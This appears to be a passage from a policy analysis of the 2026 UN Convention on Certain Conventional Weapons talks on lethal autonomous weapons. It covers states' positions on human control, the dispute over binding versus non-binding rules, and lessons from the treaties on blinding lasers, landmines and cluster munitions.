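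Mexico also wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, partly because of the risk of algorithmic bias. It welcomed references to predictability, explainability and traceability. Observers had complained in January that the December draft left out earlier language on predictability and traceability, but the text included all three requirements by July. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in international humanitarian law. The chair kept the paragraph and added clarifications. The December draft dealt separately with bias in data and with automation bias. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias in the 3 September version.

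### Duties or examples?

Even a complete list of measures would do little if governments could ignore it. The December draft said states "should" ensure human judgement and control through the listed measures, so it did not impose firm duties. By 1 September delegates were arguing over an opening line that introduced the measures with "include inter alia" (include, among other things). Bangladesh warned that such wording could turn "essential safeguards into options".

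The ICRC insisted that every measure was necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Its delegate pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration, and that some required only that a user be able to do something, such as deactivate a weapon. The ICRC thought that making such general measures optional would leave them meaningless.

Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Finland accepted them as a non-exhaustive list of examples. Israel called them practical tools and proposed that control "can include, where appropriate" the items listed. It said South Korea and the United States, among others, understood the paragraph the same way.

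Norway described the chair's opening line as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted the measures to be mandatory but settled for the ambiguity, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." The ambiguity made consensus easier, but two armies could interpret the same measures differently. One might refuse to field a munition that nobody can deactivate, while the other might field it after deciding that deactivation is not appropriate for that type of weapon.

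### What governments thought they had accepted

A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said it would join the consensus because the elements created no new obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. It said the references to control and human judgement did not "establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, the word "must" in the text reflected obligations that each state already had. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, did not accept that these provisions were customary law binding on all states.

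The chair agreed to put the statement on record, and no other delegation asked to respond, though this does not make it the group's agreed interpretation. Other governments had taken similar positions. Israel wanted the text to make clear that human judgement and control are not a separate legal rule. Denmark agreed that the law contains no such explicit rule, but thought that complying with existing rules always takes some human involvement.

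The ICRC also denied that control over effects was a new standard because, in its view, existing law already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. A government that accepts this view has demanding duties even if Türkiye is right that the report added nothing, while one that rejects it can endorse the report and change very little.

Several delegations commented on the text on 3 September, before the last changes. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further cuts could put the whole package at risk. Switzerland also wanted the text to keep the two-tier approach and thought, on a first reading, that it did. France saw a great deal of progress and said it could live with the text, reminding delegates that it was not a treaty. Britain found the new version clearer and more concise. Panama had preferred the original order, "human judgment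 and control", but had said on 1 September that it could accept the reversal together with Ireland's proposal.

The American influence is clearest in the formula that connects control to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Under this formula, people can put their judgements into effect through measures taken before use, which would also suit a military that relies on approvals and limits set in advance.

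After the adoption, the chair called the elements "a monumental result" and acknowledged that they were no delegation's preferred outcome. Austria told the United Nations preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" because a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and important paragraphs had been removed. But it considered the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted states to negotiate a protocol based on it.

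In a statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had praised the draft for combining prohibitions with regulations and for emphasising the human role. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), published three days after the adoption, it concluded that the final report did not reflect all the progress the group had made. Like Austria, Human Rights Watch still thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

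Russia also welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It told the preparatory committee that human control is important for complying with the law, and that each state should decide what form that control takes.

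## Should the rule be binding law, and why is that undecided?

The elements that states adopted in September could still become a protocol, a political declaration or a guide to existing law. The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, could have chosen one of these but postponed the decision until 2028. Delegates tend to argue about two questions at once: whether autonomous weapons need new rules, and whether whatever governments agree should be legally binding. These questions are separate, because governments could write existing duties into a protocol without adding to them, or promise new restraint in a non-binding declaration.

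### What a treaty would add

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol at the conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, the ICRC and the Stop Killer Robots campaign also want binding law.

They argue, in part, that governments read the existing law differently, for example on how many strikes count as one attack. A protocol could settle that point by requiring someone to authorise further strikes after a set time. Non-binding guidance could include the same wording, but a government that disliked it could keep to its own reading without breaking a legal obligation. However, vague wording would remain vague in a binding protocol. If the protocol copied the September text, it would include a list of control measures that governments could not agree to call either mandatory or optional.

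A treaty would also give its parties equal duties. An army that scraps a munition because nobody can recall it loses a capability, and will scrap it more readily if its rivals must do the same. This works only if the rivals also join and each side can check whether the other complies, which is hard when the difference between a compliant weapon and a prohibited one lies in software.

One argument for a treaty is that it would let governments hold each other accountable even when nobody gets hurt. If an army launched a munition over a town with no means of calling it off, and it hit only a radar, other governments might struggle to prove that anyone broke the existing rules. If a treaty required a working recall link, the army would have violated it at launch, and the other parties could demand that it stop, whereas under a political declaration they could only complain of a broken promise.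 A treaty can also oblige governments to make violations a crime in their own law.

Supporters expect a treaty to stigmatise autonomous weapons even among governments that do not join it. Their favourite precedent is the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties by May 2026. But a laser built to blind people is easy to recognise by its purpose, whereas an ordinary drone can have an autonomous function that nobody notices. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably create more stigma than a general duty of human control, because the public could more easily understand what it forbids.

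The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to launch negotiations in November because an arms race was already spreading these weapons. Delay makes strict rules harder to agree, since armies defend the weapons they have already bought, as some governments did when they presented their own systems to the expert group in 2018.

### The case against binding rules

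The United States argued for a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises its reasons. The United States said that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also said that governments could apply a non-binding text at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed.

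Russia likewise contends that existing law governs these weapons, according to Jurist, and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

The claim that existing law is enough is an argument against new duties, but a weak one against making the rule binding. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several other states that contain prohibitions "on the basis of international humanitarian law". A government that thinks such prohibitions restate the law could accept them in a protocol without taking on new duties. It might still hesitate because courts and other states could later read more into the words than it meant.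 That worry is reasonable for a phrase like "control and human judgement", which has no settled meaning, but it also suggests that existing law is less clear than its defenders say.

The argument from changing technology is strongest against detailed rules. If negotiators fixed a maximum search time today, better sensors might make a longer search safe within a few years, and a rule requiring a radio link would do little good where the enemy can jam the link. A duty to foresee and limit a weapon's effects is less likely to have these problems, because it applies to any sensor and any software. States can also amend treaties, as they did with the CCW's rules on mines.

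Negotiators can put the lasting duties in a treaty and leave the details to guidance. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France called at the conference for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. The CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war already works this way, since its technical annex lists voluntary best practices.

The American plan would not have been quick either. It allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version of the non-binding document, whereas the seven states wanted a draft protocol by November 2027. If the parties had adopted that draft at once and twenty states had ratified it within eighteen months, it would have entered into force in late 2029. This timetable was never realistic, because adoption requires consensus, but the obstacle would have been opposition to a treaty rather than the time a treaty takes.

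Security worries are harder to answer. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and that every state with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 explains why this appeals to Japan. Russia and North Korea voted against negotiations at the UN in October, and China abstained. A protocol without those three would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'.

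This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. If a protocol only repeated what the law already forbids, joining it alone would put Japan at almost no disadvantage. Joining would endanger Japan's security only if the protocol required more than existing law does, or more than a government's own reading of that law.

### What each side proposed in November

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
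|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven states submitted their paper three days before the conference opened. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining differences while drafting a protocol, instead of repeating the same discussions.

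The large European countries did not support them. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had joined the United States in resisting binding rules, Stanciuc reports. Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Yet a year earlier, France and Germany had been among 42 parties that said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument" based on the chair's draft, in a paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). That paper did not ask for the instrument to be legally binding, so Austria and Germany could both sign it.

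Switzerland, which presided over the conference, tried to use the same ambiguity. WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026) describes Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, going from delegate to delegate at a reception on the first evening with a paragraph on his phone. The paragraph would allow negotiations to begin and let states decide later whether the agreement would be legally or politically binding. A Peruvian colleague nodded, and Wollenmann moved on to the American and Russian representatives.

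Russia did more to obstruct the conference than to propose an alternative. It objected to the agenda and demanded new rules of procedure to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking. Delegates therefore negotiated in informal sessions closed to the public from Tuesday, and finished at 4.30 on Saturday morning without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure. They also dropped the opening part of the final declaration and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, does not name the states that objected.

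Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

### What the new mandate leaves open

The parties told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapon systems and how states can implement them. The decision does not use the word "negotiate", and "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, under which the group was to elaborate "possible measures". The change since 2023 is that the group must produce the instrument itself rather than elements of one.

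As it drafts, the group must still work out how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether states need to codify the law and develop it further. Its report must then recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The ICRC wants negotiators to take up bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that behave unpredictably, both missing from the September text. It says the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support.

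Leaving the form of the rule undecided favours opponents of a treaty, because without a decision there is no treaty. Supporters need consensus twice, first for a recommendation in the group's report and then to adopt the protocol, and opponents can block either step.

Leaving the instrument's legal status undecided will also affect the drafting. The September text lost its paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons because of a dispute over "shall" and "should", and that dispute could recur with every duty in the new instrument. Drafters who don't know whether they are writing law may avoid the firm verbs a protocol would need, or write sentences that would work equally well as law or advice.

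Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, defended it by saying that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, but was encouraged by the large majority that had spoken for one. Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator and complained that it delayed prohibitions on weapons that target people.

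These judgements measure the mandate against different standards. It gives the group a more ambitious task than the 2023 mandate did, and two years for it instead of three. But the parties gave up the word "protocol", the 2027 deadline and 15 of the 25 meeting days for that year, all of which the seven states had asked for. The Swiss had brokered the deal and had reason to present it well, but their point about consensus is correct. It explains why the conference could not do better, but it does not show that the mandate will produce a rule.

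### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists quote several figures, and they measure different things:

- **98 states.** Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives this count for the mid-point of the November conference. Jurist describes it as the number "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is a looser test than the campaign's headline suggests.
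- **163 states.** On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.
- **76 states.** Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts the governments that had declared themselves ready, by early September, to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW. Some have never explicitly supported a binding instrument.
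- **130 states.** The same monitoring team, which belongs to Stop Killer Robots, has recorded this many expressing general support for a binding instrument at some point since it began counting.

The October vote is the largest of these figures for a single occasion, but it was not a vote for a treaty. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva, yet none of them was among the five opponents in New York. Committee resolutions also create no legal obligations, so supporting one commits a government to little. The figure of 98 bears more directly on whether the rule should be binding, but it comes from campaigners who want a treaty and had to classify each statement themselves.

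General Assembly votes show more about who is opposed. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. By October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them in voting against even a call to negotiate.

### Would supporters do better outside the CCW?

Majorities count for more in the General Assembly, which can open treaty negotiations by a vote, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States and Russia could take part in the negotiations, but neither could block the text alone. A group of willing governments could also call its own conference and set its own voting rules, as the states behind the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. After the 2021 review conference failed, the United Nations Association of the UK said the conditions were the same as those that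 had led to those two treaties, and accused the CCW of letting a few states hold the majority hostage.

Both routes would probably be faster, but the governments that voted against the October resolution would be unlikely to join the resulting treaty. It would then not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, and perhaps not China. The treaty could still affect these countries if, for example, its parties refused to supply components or to host an ally's operations involving weapons the parties had renounced. It is less clear that they would do this to the United States.

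Wollenmann told WOZ that the CCW talks were among the last on the law of war in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together, and that this cooperation was valuable in itself. The United States has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council but still takes part in the CCW talks. Governments that care most about what the largest armies do have good reason to keep it involved.

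The CCW's record is the main argument on the other side. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had blocked progress towards binding rules at the previous review conference, after eight years of talks. Reaching Critical Will reported that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, with no general debate. Having the major powers in the talks is worth the delay only if they eventually accept limits that change how they use these weapons, rather than just restating duties they already have.

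Supporters do not have to choose yet, because the new mandate does not prevent the General Assembly from acting in parallel. A credible plan to negotiate in New York might help in Geneva by giving governments that prefer consensus a reason to make concessions. The risk is that many will treat the mandate as a reason to wait. The expert group meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027 and will have 20 days of meetings before it must report. The seven states had wanted more days than that for 2027 alone.

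## What is lost when the rule is cut down to what all will accept?

In August 2026 the ICRC called the CCW's draft text "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, but complained in the same paper that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. Throughout the talks, supporters of strict rules have had to choose between accepting wording that no government will block and holding out for more, which might get them nothing. If they accept, they could lose the option of banning a class of weapons, the moral reasons for human control, a standard higher than what armies already do, and a burden of proof that falls on whoever wants to use the weapon.

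### A ban on weapons that target people

Part of the ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC took this part from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which banned those mines. The proposed ban would also cover any other autonomous weapon whose target profile represents people, such as one that searches for them from a distance by recognising a uniform or a face.

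The SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry gun used on the border between the two Koreas, shows what difference the ban would make. It has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system, so in theory it could find and shoot a person without anyone deciding to fire, though it is unclear how easily its users could switch it to that mode (Bode and Huelss, 2018, *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*). The ban would outlaw that mode outright, whereas under a general duty of control an army could defend it by arguing that civilians never enter the border strip and that officers had foreseen every likely shot.

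Some scholars who want binding rules doubt that a ban is the right kind. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers. Autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than a recognisable object like a mine, so it is hard to say which weapons a ban would cover. They recommend writing a duty of human control into the law instead. If they are right, supporters gave up little when the talks turned from prohibition to control.

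Their objection is convincing against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but less so against the ICRC's narrower one, because the Ottawa treaty bans certain mines based on how they are set off. A soldier may lawfully fire a Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls, by pressing a switch. The same mine becomes illegal if the soldier attaches a tripwire so that the victim sets it off. States have therefore already distinguished between a person's decision to fire and an automatic trigger. Enforcement is the harder problem, because an inspector can see a tripwire but not a setting in a drone's software.

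A ban is still formally possible, because the mandate that states adopted in November does not exclude one. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had renewed their call for a ban in August, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Supporters could not have secured a ban in the CCW by insisting on it, because any opponent could have blocked the whole text. But they are losing time, because until at least 2028 armies can buy weapons of this kind without breaking any specific rule.

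### The moral reasons for control

The September text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to select a person to kill has a different reason for wanting control. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that relying on the legal reason is risky, because if the objection is that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, the weapons become acceptable once they can.

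Governments can adopt a rule without agreeing on why they support it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorised agreement". Austria can want human control to protect dignity and Britain can want it to ensure compliance, and both can sign the same text. No signatory has to abandon its moral views, whereas a text that stated one government's moral reasons might lose the others' support.

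Dropping the moral reasons makes little difference now, but it could greatly weaken the rule once the technology has improved, because lawyers interpret a treaty partly in light of its purpose. If the only stated purpose of human control is compliance with the law, an army with very accurate drones could argue that the same sentence requires less control than it once did.

The law of war does leave some room for moral objections. Since 1899 its treaties have included the Martens clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch notes that critics of blinding lasers and autonomous weapons appealed to this clause. But governments disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal, so it is a weak substitute for a moral purpose written into the rule.

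Rosert and Sauer also give a tactical reason for basing the campaign on dignity. They expect the public to react more strongly to the idea of machines deciding who dies than to a technical claim about target recognition. Most campaigners use both arguments, but a text negotiated by consensus will tend to contain only the reason that every government shares.

### A standard higher than current practice

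International relations scholars used to explain new norms mostly through public debate, in which campaigners persuade governments to write rules. Bode and Huelss argue that norms also grow out of what armed forces do. An army adopts a procedure because it is quick or keeps its soldiers safe. Officers teach it to others, it becomes routine, and people come to see it as the proper way to act, although nobody ever debated whether it was right. Their later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, applies this argument to weapons already in use, such as air defences.

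Their main example is the American use of armed drones. Drone strikes became a normal way to fight terrorism while lawyers were still arguing about whether they were legal, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of them. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because voters may have approved for other reasons, such as fear of terrorism. Bode and Huelss also acknowledge that the practice falls far short of creating customary law, which requires states to act consistently and to believe that the law permits or requires what they do. The danger they describe is therefore the political one that an established practice makes a stricter rule harder to agree on.

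Under a consensus rule, a limit can be no stricter than the least willing state will accept. Suppose five states are discussing how long a munition may search for targets. Their armies want search times of half an hour, one hour, two hours, six hours and nine hours, and no state will accept a limit below its own army's figure. The limit then cannot be lower than nine hours. Three of the five would accept two hours, but they cannot adopt that limit if the other two object. Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, warns more generally in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that the CCW can work as a "regulatory ceiling".

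The nine-hour limit might even do harm. The army that used to stop after half an hour could now extend its searches and say it was well within the international standard. States can reduce this risk by stating in the agreement that the limit does not replace stricter national rules.

But practice also sets the standard when states agree on nothing, so this argument counts against delay as much as against a weak text. It also counts against relying on strict rules alone. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the scholar Herbert Lin's example of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War. Treaty rules from the 1930s generally required a submarine's crew to get a merchant ship's passengers and sailors to safety before sinking it. Submarines could hardly be used effectively under these rules, and Germany, Britain and the United States all came to ignore them in at least some waters. The Nuremberg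 tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and Americans had done the same.

### Who has to prove what?

Critics could prove a breach of a ban on weapons that target people just by showing what a weapon was built or set to attack. A breach of a general duty of control would be harder to prove, because they would have to show that the weapon's users could not foresee and limit its effects in a particular place. The evidence for that is in test results, software and mission orders, which armies keep secret. The users' government could also reply that its officers had exercised judgement.

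Existing law puts some of the burden on armed forces. Attackers must presume a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and many states must review new weapons, though they rarely publish the results.

A similar problem affects the decision to make a rule at all. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that in the early 1990s the ICRC had trouble interesting governments in the issue of blinding lasers. A few wanted the weapons, but many others were indifferent to a problem "the urgency of which had not been proved". The United States now argues that nobody has shown a need for new limits on autonomous weapons. If campaigners must first point to a large number of victims, they will get a preventive rule only after the harm it was meant to prevent.

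People who want to restrict a weapon, especially one that might spare civilians, can reasonably be asked for some evidence, but not for evidence that only the other side holds. Nunn suggests a modest remedy based on the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war, which banned no weapon but required states to record what they had used and help clear it. For autonomous weapons, states could record which system they used, where and with what settings, and share enough of this for others to investigate civilian deaths. Such a duty would do more to shift the burden of proof than a sentence about human judgement, and a government that rejects every new limit on its weapons might still accept it.

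### If governments refuse, is the demand mistaken?

Even if a strict treaty is unlikely, that does not show that states ought not to adopt it. Opponents often call such a treaty unrealistic, and they may be right that it will not happen soon. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example of a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and explains that he is too selfish to do anything else. His selfishness makes him unlikely to stop, but it does not excuse him. Likewise, Russia's refusal to accept a ban on weapons that target people is no evidence that the ban is wrong.

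Unlike the man with the rubbish, a government may refuse because it believes the ban would leave its citizens less safe, and others have to answer that argument. Estlund's example rules out treating the refusal itself as the argument.

"Feasible" can also mean several things. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could bring it about. They distinguish hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, which rule a proposal out, from soft ones, such as institutions, money and culture, which make it less likely to succeed and which people can often change over time. A duty to keep a radio link to a drone through heavy jamming faces something close to a hard constraint. The CCW's practice of deciding by consensus is a soft one, since Rosert and Sauer point out that the convention does not necessarily require consensus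 and that its parties could, in theory, vote.

Feasibility also depends on what people attempt. A common test of feasibility is how likely a proposal is to succeed if people try to achieve it. If nobody proposes a ban, its absence from a treaty doesn't show whether it could have succeeded. Bode et al. (2023) reason similarly about autonomous weapons, arguing that new legal norms could be possible if one or more states led a process outside the CCW. A treaty will remain infeasible if every potential leader waits for someone else to make it feasible.

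This reasoning can be too convenient, because it lets campaigners blame any failure on not having pushed hard enough. Campaigners have demanded meaningful human control since 2013, and American and Israeli opposition at the UN has hardened since 2024. Repeated failure eventually becomes evidence that a demand will not succeed in that forum.

Supporters therefore have to ask both what all states ought to do and what supporters ought to do if some states will not do it. These questions are easy to confuse. Philosophers illustrate the difference with Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but will never finish the review if he accepts the job. He ought to accept and write the review, but given that he won't write it, many people conclude that he should decline and let someone else do it.

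Austria can plan around an expected American or Russian veto without conceding that the veto is justified. Neither country can cite its own unwillingness to accept a treaty as a reason why the treaty asks too much.

### The case for a modest rule

A modest rule may prevent more harm than a strict one if the states that use the most weapons obey it. Suppose, for illustration, that a type of autonomous weapon would kill 1,000 civilians over ten years without a new rule. A strict treaty that reduces the deaths its members cause by 80 per cent saves 40 lives if those members would have caused only 50 of the deaths. A modest rule that every state accepts saves 100 lives if it reduces deaths by 10 per cent.

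The result changes if the strict treaty also influences states that stay outside it. If stigma leads them to cause 10 per cent fewer deaths, the treaty saves another 95 people, for a total of 135, which is more than the modest rule saves. The result also changes if the modest rule does little more than repeat what armies already do, since a 1 per cent reduction in deaths would save only 10 people. The case for the modest rule therefore depends on it changing what at least some of the major military powers do, and is weakest when governments accepted the text because they thought it changed nothing.

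Negotiators can also improve an agreed text later. When states adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, they left out an article extending it to civil wars, although they had agreed on the principle. They filled the gap in 2001 by amending the convention itself. They had also left out a ban on producing the lasers, which ten states wanted and four opposed. Those in favour put on record that a later conference could return to the ban, but states have never added it. States seem to find it easier to complete something they have agreed in principle than to reopen a dispute that one side lost, so a ban on weapons that target people may be hard to add once a protocol is in force.

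Asking how to secure control also exposes empty promises. Germany's governing parties called for a ban on autonomous weapons in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018, and in 2018 President Emmanuel Macron of France told *Wired* that he was "dead against" them. These positions were popular and easy to take. But when delegates had to specify which weapons to prohibit, France and Germany backed the 2022 European proposal, which covered only weapons completely outside human control. A discussion of principle alone might never have revealed how narrow their ban would be.

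Practical questions are just as difficult for those who demand human approval of every attack, since that rule would outlaw a ship's missile defences. Detailed negotiation forces both sides to say what they mean, but a vague text can let them stop negotiating before they have done so, as the September wording on control partly did.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring anti-personnel lasers illegal in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC responded by holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, on topics from the range of the lasers to the psychological effects of sudden blindness. Doswald-Beck reports that as late as January 1995, the United States was the only delegation at a preparatory meeting to oppose having any protocol. States expected to decide by consensus, so its opposition alone would have been enough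 to block the protocol.

That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on ten active or dormant American programmes, including a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. In July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, supporting a ban. On 1 September Perry announced that the United States would back a ban, and states adopted the protocol six weeks later.

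The protocol on blinding lasers is the best evidence that political pressure can make a seemingly impossible demand feasible, but it is also good evidence for compromise. The ICRC had proposed prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare. The protocol instead prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and requires states to take feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers. Britain and the United States insisted on this narrower approach because they feared that soldiers who used ordinary range-finding lasers might face war crimes charges.

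The compromise still changed what armies did. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser during the conference, even though the protocol's exception for lasers aimed at optical equipment might have allowed it. Doswald-Beck concluded in 1996 that states were following the protocol's general aim rather than exploiting its loopholes. The moral objection to blinding people therefore still influenced states, even though the protocol did not state it in full.

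Two differences make the ban on blinding lasers a less encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons. First, states gave up very little by renouncing blinding lasers, because they could keep every other military laser, whereas they expect autonomy to become useful in almost every kind of weapon. Second, everyone can imagine going blind, but Rosert and Sauer note that autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, so a photograph of a victim would look like one from any other attack. The closest equivalent to a blinding laser is an autonomous weapon that targets people, which negotiators could prohibit while still allowing most other uses of autonomy.

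### Landmines

In 1996 the CCW's members strengthened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel ones. They distinguished "dumb" mines from "smart" ones that destroy or deactivate themselves, and allowed armies to keep using both under certain conditions. Canada and other governments that wanted a ban began separate negotiations the same year. There, a two-thirds majority could make decisions, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. After fourteen months they signed the Ottawa treaty. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text.

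The weak agreement disappointed so many governments that it helped to produce the strong one, the Ottawa treaty. That treaty also affected countries that never joined, and Rosert and Sauer reported in 2020 that it had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines. It is the strongest case against assuming that a treaty without the major powers is useless.

The 1996 rules also proved useful. The United States, Russia, China and India have all accepted them, so they bind several armies that the Ottawa treaty does not. Supporters could have both a modest rule for everyone and a strict one for states willing to accept it.

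Recent events have weakened the Ottawa example. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about a Russian attack, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, which shows that even a popular ban can lose members when they believe they need the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, partly because of new use, production and acquisition. The treaty's members and their partners still made progress elsewhere, with 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed that year, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

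Governments are likely to feel that need more strongly with autonomous weapons. Campaigners against mines had victims' hospital records and studies suggesting that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Nobody has comparable evidence that autonomous weapons are of little military use. Nunn adds that the spread of autonomous weapons would be harder to undo, because deminers can map and clear a minefield, whereas targeting methods spread through software, training and contracts.

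Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are also in a stronger position than in 2020. That year, Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in favour of a ban and saw no government ready to lead as Canada had, so they advised against leaving the CCW. Far more states now support binding rules, and several have drafted proposals together. It is still unknown whether any of them would host and pay for separate negotiations.

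### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode until a civilian picks them up. Campaigners against these weapons left the CCW after one failed attempt in 2006, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. Rosert and Sauer report that only 25 states had backed a Swedish declaration calling for action, and supporters feared that too few would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate elsewhere. Enough states accepted, and in 2008 they adopted a treaty banning almost all cluster munitions.

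The United States, Russia and China did not join the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. The CCW's members kept negotiating a weaker protocol that these countries might accept. Their 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed many newer ones. The United States argued that the protocol would cover a large part of the world's stockpiles, including its own. About fifty states, most of them members of the 2008 treaty, rejected the draft because it would have given new legal approval to weapons they had just banned. The ICRC also objected that states would, for the first time, be adopting a humanitarian treaty weaker than one already in force.

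This is the only one of the three cases in which supporters of a strict rule turned down a modest one. They protected the stigma that the 2008 treaty had created, but left the largest owners of cluster munitions without any specific limit on them. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since 2022, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. The rejected protocol might not have prevented much of this, since it allowed many newer munitions and gave states years to comply with some of its rules, and nobody can say with confidence how many lives it would have saved.

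States negotiating on autonomous weapons, unlike those in 2011, have no strict treaty that a weak protocol could undermine. Rejecting a modest text in 2028 would protect only the hope of a better one. The reasoning of 2011 would apply if a group of states first agreed to ban weapons that target people and the CCW then produced a protocol that permitted such weapons.

The protocol rejected in 2011 ran into trouble over wording that would have declared newer cluster munitions acceptable. A text that limits how armies use autonomous weapons is a gain even if the limits are loose, but one that declares some of those weapons acceptable could make a later ban harder to win. Negotiators could guard against this by stating in the text that the rules are a minimum and that silence about a weapon does not mean approval.
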